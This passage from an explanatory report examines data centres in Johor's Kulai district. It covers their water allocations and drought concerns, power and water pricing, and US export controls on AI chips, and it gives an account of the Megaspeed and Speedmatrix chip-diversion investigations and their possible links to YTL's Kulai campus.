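Mohd Jafni also said that centres needing water must use reclaimed water (treated wastewater) instead of supplies from the public water company. Indah Water Konsortium, the national sewerage company, provides treated effluent from its sewage works. A reclamation plant then uses reverse osmosis, which forces the effluent through fine membranes, to make it clean enough for cooling. Johor Special Water, a state-linked company, arranges supply to the data centres.

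The programme is small compared with demand. By June 2025 data centres had asked Johor Special Water for 136 MLD of alternative water, according to The Sun's *Johor leads Malaysia with Tier 4 data centre tech and water sustainability*. A year later the federal energy and water ministry (PETRA) put the supply of reclaimed water for cooling at 12 MLD in its *Pemberitahuan Pertanyaan Dewan Rakyat* (2026). That figure may be a maximum, since The Vibes' *Johor pioneers treated wastewater supply for data centres in major sustainability push* described the arrangement as "up to" 12 MLD of effluent for two companies, Bridge and Computility. W.Media reported in May 2026 that Bridge's plant was processing 5 MLD.

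No known site in Kulai receives this reclaimed water. Bridge has a campus at Sedenak, but it built its reclamation plant for a newer campus at Ulu Tiram, east of the district. Computility's system is at Setia Eco Garden, in Iskandar Puteri. A third scheme, at Kempas in Johor Bahru, is to supply river water to the operator DayOne. Kulai may benefit indirectly if data centres elsewhere take less water from the treatment plants they share with the district.

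Johor is still looking for other water sources, and in November 2026 it was studying whether data centres could use treated water from polluted rivers, as Khairul Mohd Ali (2026) reported in *Johor kaji pusat data guna air terawat daripada sungai tercemar*.

### What the 1.05% figure covers

On 20 November 2026 Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh, the state's works and infrastructure chief, told the assembly that the 19 data centres then operating in Johor had applied for 73.088 million litres a day (MLD) of treated water. The state had approved 21.277 MLD, or 1.05% of the 2,034 MLD that Johor produces on average. Households use 904 MLD and industry 635 MLD.

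The average centre therefore asked for 3.85 MLD and got 1.12 MLD, or 29% of its request. At the WUE limit of 1.8, 1.12 MLD would cool about 26 MW of servers. A larger centre must evaporate less water per megawatt or find another source. Fazli told operators to go to Johor Special Water if they wanted more.

News reports differ on whether the centres use this water or only have permission to use it. EconoTimes wrote that they "use" it, as did The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026). Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) described it as approved supply, and a week later the Menteri Besar, Onn Hafiz, called it an approved allocation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The amount is best read as an allocation, and metered use may well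 be lower, especially at centres that have filled only some of their halls.

The figure also excludes centres that have not opened. At least 32 of the 51 projects approved by November 2025 were not yet operating a year later. The table shows what all 51 would need if they resembled the first 19, alongside a federal forecast from *Johor data centres expansions postponed*.

| Case, all of Johor | Water per day | Share of current production |
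|---|---|---|
| 19 operating centres, approved supply | 21 MLD | 1.05% |
| 51 centres at the approved average | 57 MLD | 2.8% |
| 51 centres at the requested average | 196 MLD | 9.6% |
| Federal forecast of data-centre demand in 2030 | 384 MLD | 18.9% |

Later centres may need more water than the first 19 if they are bigger, or less if they use better cooling. Even so, 1.05% is a poor guide to how much water Johor will need once all the approved centres are built.

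A low statewide percentage also doesn't rule out a local shortage. All 19 centres get their water from two treatment plants, Semangar and Sungai Johor, so they must use more than 1.05% of those plants' output. The pipes to a particular estate may limit supply even more. Fazli himself has said that the main risk over the next 10 to 20 years is clusters of centres running at once, rather than any single centre, and that supplies which look sufficient now could fail in extreme weather or when a treatment plant breaks down. Kulai, with Sedenak Tech Park and YTL's campus, has such a cluster.

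### Low dams and a federal warning

Fazli gave his figures while rejecting claims that data centres were emptying six of the state's dams. He blamed a long drought and El Niño, a periodic Pacific warming that tends to bring dry weather to the region. He expected El Niño's effects to peak in March 2027. Two of the dams, Machap and Lebam, serve no operating data centre. The other four supply Pontian and the Pasir Gudang side of Johor Bahru, while the plants that serve the 19 centres draw from the Johor River.

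This answers the specific accusation well, since a data centre cannot drain a reservoir that does not supply it. It is less reassuring about drought in general, because river levels also fall without rain. Fazli had said in The Star's *Johor water supply running fine despite over month-long dry spell* (2026) that Johor's dams hold enough water for three to six dry months.

A month earlier Johari Abdul Ghani, the federal minister in charge of MITI, had warned state governments about promising too much water to data centres. He told parliament that, in their excitement, the states "don't calculate how much water is actually available" (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). Johari could only advise them, because water supply is a state matter.

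Johor can point out that it approved less than a third of the water the 19 centres wanted. Onn Hafiz said in late November that the state judged each centre's needs against local infrastructure capacity, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026). But whether Johor has overcommitted depends on what it has promised to centres that have not yet opened, and the 21.277 MLD figure excludes them.

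### Electricity and water prices

A new electricity tariff for very large users took effect in July 2025, and in August Johor raised water tariffs for industrial and other high-volume users. Electricity prices affect a data centre's costs much more than water prices do. A centre with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.25 uses about 1,095 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra sen (a hundredth of a ringgit) per kilowatt-hour adds almost RM11 million to its annual bill. If the same centre used water at the WUE limit, an extra ringgit per cubic metre would add less than RM1.6 million a year.

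The price of water alone is therefore unlikely to make an operator give up evaporative cooling. Air cooling saves water but usually uses more electricity. If switching raised the centre's PUE from 1.25 to Johor's limit of 1.4, the centre would draw another 15 MW, which would cost about RM53 million a year at an assumed 40 sen per kilowatt-hour. The switch would pay for itself only if water cost more than RM33 per cubic metre. The committee's power to refuse water probably influences designs more than the tariff does.

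Fadillah Yusof, the federal energy and water minister, told parliament in November 2025 that revenue from data centres was enough to safeguard the supply system (Choy, 2025, *Water supply to data centres only 21% to 28% of initial requests*). The revenue may be enough for pipes and treatment plants, but it would help little in a drought.

### How many households?

Bank Negara Malaysia, the central bank, has estimated that a 50 MW data centre uses as much water as 2,200 households and as much electricity as 22,000. The 7,000 MW planned for Johor is 140 times as large, so at the same rates it would use as much water as 308,000 households and as much electricity as about 3.1 million.

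The ratio of 4.16 MLD per 100 MW fits the other evidence. At that rate, a 50 MW centre uses 2.08 MLD, or about 945 litres a day for each of the 2,200 households, which is reasonable for a family of four or five. The 7,000 MW would need about 290 MLD, a third of what all Johor's households use now. W.Media's figure of 675 million cubic metres to cool 5,000 MW looks far too high if it means a year's supply. At the same ratio, 5,000 MW would need about 76 million cubic metres a year.

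These totals are rough upper figures because developers may never build much of the 7,000 MW, and tenants may not fill what they do build. Air cooling and reclaimed water would further reduce the demand for drinking-quality water. A centre that drew 50 MW all month would use about 1,600 kilowatt-hours for each of the 22,000 households in the bank's comparison, which is a lot for an ordinary Malaysian home, so the bank may have assumed that centres run well below their rated capacity. At full load, the household equivalent would be higher.

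### Protests and complaints

Public anger over water had been building before residents protested in February 2026 in Iskandar Puteri, a coastal city south of Kulai. During the November 2025 assembly debate on the Tier 1 and Tier 2 halt, a member raised the data centres' water consumption and said complaints about supply disruptions were increasing every year. W.Media reported a widespread belief among local people that data centres took public resources and gave them nothing back.

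Also in February, viral posts wrongly blamed data centres for scheduled water cuts in Simpang Renggam and Benut. Bernama reported that Fazli called this slander because no data centre in either area receives water. The drought had depleted the river that supplies the local treatment plant. In November 2025, W.Media had traced other disruptions to pollution, including pollution from a sand-mining accident that closed four treatment plants.

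All of these disputes arose outside Kulai, so they are poor evidence of what people in the district think. Kulai may face more of the same pressure if the state moves data centres away from cities. The Vibes' *Johor moves to curb high-water data centres amid environmental concerns* (2026) quotes an expert who favoured moving them from populated areas to Kulai and Pontian, the district that includes Benut, where the water cuts were.

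## Chip-smuggling investigations and US controls, 2025 to 2026

US export law limits which chips data-centre tenants in Kulai can install and whom those chips can serve. Chinese companies have been unable to import the most advanced US chips directly since 2022, and US officials worry about two ways around that ban. One is re-export, in which a company brings chips into Malaysia and then sends them on to China. The other is remote compute, in which the chips stay in a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese firm rents their use over a network.

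Sending restricted chips to China without a US licence is smuggling. Renting them to Chinese customers in Malaysian data centres was generally legal until November 2026. In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Mustaffa (2026) described this as a loophole that Washington was moving to close. A Chinese customer at a Kulai data centre is therefore not evidence that chips left Malaysia.

### What the US rules restrict

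Since 17 November 2023 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere. BIS repeated this on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, and *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gave Malaysia as an example of where such a company might be. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not freely buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them from a company that was not Chinese.

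The US has also relaxed one control. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has judged applications to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers must meet conditions including testing in the US and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Shipping an H200 to China without a licence is still illegal.

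BIS announced a much broader rule on 16 November 2026, due to take effect three days later. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). This part of the rule mainly targets re-export and includes the exemption for US-headquartered companies that may favour YTL's American tenants.

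A second part deals with remote compute by controlling the supply of chips to the data centre. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Linked data centres count together. Existing centres that provide this much have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

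TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight GPUs each. At about 10 kW per server, those servers would have an IT load of just under 1 MW. Even a small AI hall in Kulai could exceed the threshold if a Chinese company used all of it.

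The second part exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees, if the operator meets reporting requirements. This could help Bridge, whose anchor tenant at Sedenak is ByteDance. But it is unclear what ByteDance runs there, and any machines it also used to train a language model would not qualify.

### What Malaysian law requires

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Since July 2025, however, it has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country. Data centres do not have to disclose their end users.

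Customs officers can check a shipment when an exporter applies for a permit, but they cannot easily notice missing chips if nobody recorded their arrival. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

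Teoh reported that Nvidia itself requires its cloud partners, which include YTL, to provide some information about their customers and limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. People in the industry estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity served the Chinese market. Nvidia's cap applies to each cloud partner separately, while the estimate covers the whole country and includes centres that may have no Nvidia chips, so it does not show that any partner broke the cap. The estimate is also hard to check because data centres don't have to name their users.

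### Inquiries before November 2026

Malaysian police opened an inquiry in April 2025 after US allegations that companies were illicitly obtaining AI chips and diverting them through Malaysia. They are investigating, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies took part. The trade ministry, MITI, leads the wider effort, which includes customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator.

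On 14 November 2026, the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, called the inquiry very complex, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). He did not say whether the evidence supported the allegations.

Singapore was also investigating several companies in 2025, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based "neocloud", or company that specialises in renting out AI chips. It was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri, south of Kulai. Singapore's authorities later said they had received only limited information or help from the US.

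At least one landlord acted well before the governments did. Bridge removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian data centres in February 2026, after the US began investigating the company, according to Faisal's *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (2026). US banks that had lent to the facility tightened their terms.

### MITI changes its position

Megaspeed became a political problem in November 2026, when new attention to its links with Nvidia led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on the 12th. Faisal says Huang has since returned. The resignation put more pressure on Malaysia to explain what it knew about Speedmatrix.

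Two days earlier, on 10 November, Johari had said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On 13 November his ministry, MITI, said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026), it was working with customs to find out whether any chips Speedmatrix brought into Malaysia had been re-exported and, if so, whether this was legal. Officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but the ministry said such visits were routine monitoring and did not amount to clearance.

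MITI had earlier said there was nothing to investigate. It was now checking Speedmatrix's shipments, but did not claim to have found new evidence. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out through Malaysia, and that neither Singapore nor the US had made a formal request.

Saifuddin described the police inquiry a day later. His account may be consistent with Johari's, since the police were investigating diversion through Malaysia in general and Saifuddin did not name Speedmatrix as a suspect. But the police had been reporting their progress to MITI, so Johari's first statement left out part of what the government was doing.

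After BIS announced its rule, Johari said data-centre operators should comply with it. Malaysia also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects in the country, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

On 19 November the deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review of chips brought into or routed through Malaysia. Local authorities would check whether companies had re-exported the chips and whether the shipments complied with Malaysian law, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). The review was broader than the earlier check on Speedmatrix.

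### The US blacklists Speedmatrix

On 24 November, Malaysian time, the US added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its Entity List. Companies on the list cannot acquire AI chips and other sensitive US technology without a licence. One of the five, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore company owned by Alibaba.

The US listed three of the seven under Malaysia: Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International. MITI replied that only the first two were Malaysian, because PT Megaspeed is an Indonesian company with no data-centre business in Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

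According to Mustaffa, the US cited a "significant risk" that the three companies were involved in diverting advanced hardware. This is an official judgement about risk, not a criminal charge or conviction. EconoTimes reports that the US Justice Department is separately leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed's chip sales.

The evidence that Nvidia chips reach China is stronger than the evidence that they pass through Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today carried a Bloomberg report that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. According to Faisal, Huang told the US Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Neither account traces those chips to Speedmatrix or Johor.

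MITI asked MIDA, the federal investment agency, to advise every data-centre operator not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven companies. Operators had strong commercial reasons to follow the advice. DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, began contacting its lenders the same day. It told them it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 MW from it in Malaysia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), published on 3 December.

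The 18 MW was less than 1% of DayOne's contracted capacity, so losing the tenant costs it little. Keeping Speedmatrix could have cost it much more by blocking a multibillion-dollar US share listing. Faisal reported that DayOne had put the listing on hold and might revive it in 2027, but only if it had removed every link to Megaspeed.

### What connects the case to Kulai

Two reports connect Speedmatrix to YTL. In one, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. YTL's known data centres in the state are on its Kulai campus.

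The second is a set of internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed. They include a May 2025 agreement with YTL DC South for 96 MW over seven years, worth $897 million, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The record doesn't name the site, but the name YTL DC South and the New York Times report both point to the Kulai campus.

The records also list agreements with other Malaysian landlords. The table adds what is known about DayOne.

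| Landlord | Agreement | Connection to Kulai |
|---|---|---|
| YTL DC South | 96 MW, $897 million | Probable |
| Computility | 100 MW, $781 million, proposed | None known; it has a site in Iskandar Puteri |
| Bridge | $122 million | Possible; it has a campus at Sedenak and another outside the district |
| GDS, probably DayOne under its former name | $66 million; DayOne rented out 18 MW | None known |
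| Brightray Science | $53 million | None known |

Reuters could not establish which of the transactions in the records went ahead. Even if the YTL agreement did, Speedmatrix may not have received the full 96 MW, because the whole Kulai campus had only 110 MW in operation in February 2026.

The price suggests that YTL was acting as a landlord and that Speedmatrix would have brought its own chips. The agreement works out at about $1.3 million per megawatt a year, or $111 per kilowatt a month, which is plausible for space and power but far too low to include the use of GPUs.

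Its largest recorded purchases from Aivres, a California supplier with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, include 6,516 servers with H100 or H200 chips and 249 "computing modules" with newer GB300 chips. The modules cost about $3.2 million each, so they are probably whole racks. At 10 kW per server and 120 kW per rack, the equipment would have an IT load of about 95 MW.

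That is almost exactly the capacity in the YTL agreement, though the match may be a coincidence. Speedmatrix had therefore arranged enough space in Malaysia for the chips in those orders, so the size of the orders alone is not a sign of smuggling, but the agreement does not prove that the chips stayed there.

In another match in the records, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and Alibaba's Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. If these are the same machines, Speedmatrix apparently bought them to rent to Alibaba as remote compute. Reuters could not confirm who used all the equipment or whether the companies had any US licences they needed.

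YTL Power responded on 20 November, before Reuters published the records. The Star reported that the company denied any part in the transfer of chips to Chinese customers and called the reports "speculative and unsubstantiated". The company also said that its services complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to Malaysiakini's *YTL Power denies Johor data centre facilitated Nvidia chip transfers to China* (2026). It added that the new US curbs did not affect its data centres.

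YTL's denial can be true even if Speedmatrix was its tenant, since a landlord can rent out space without transferring any chips. The public evidence that Speedmatrix was a tenant is good but indirect, because YTL has not publicly confirmed it as a customer. There is no public evidence that anyone smuggled chips out of Kulai.

### Shares and lending

YTL Power lost about RM5.5 billion, or an eighth of its market value, in the week of 10 November. Teoh reported that investors were trying to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. At about RM4.1 to the dollar, the agreement in the Megaspeed records would bring YTL about RM3.7 billion in revenue over seven years, and much less in profit. The possible loss of this one tenant therefore does not explain such a large fall. Investors may also have feared that YTL would lose other Chinese business or have trouble getting chips, or they may have overestimated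 Megaspeed's importance.

Speedmatrix could still have been a major customer. Its 96 MW would be about a third of the 298 MW YTL had contracted by June 2026, if that total included the Speedmatrix agreement. Without Speedmatrix, YTL would have to find another tenant for much of its campus while also starting buildings that had no customers.

Other companies' shares fell after BIS announced its rule. On 17 November, shares in the contractor MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35%, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

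Lenders had become cautious even before the rule. Bankers told Teoh that about half of financing deals for upcoming data centres in Malaysia had stalled, and they expected delays of up to six months while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said that no lender would lend to a company once the US had opened an investigation into it. It is unclear how many of the stalled deals were for data centres in Kulai.

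The effects will probably differ between developers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had not left Johor but had become more selective, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers might struggle to raise funds. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously, said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". He gave no calculation, so this is only a rough guess.

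He also said that some developers had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, with half meant for Chinese clients, because the expected profit could outweigh the penalty for not using it. This may partly explain why Tenaga had agreed to supply data centres with about eight times as much power as they were drawing in March 2026. If the Chinese clients don't come, developers will have to find other tenants for that power or pay the penalties.
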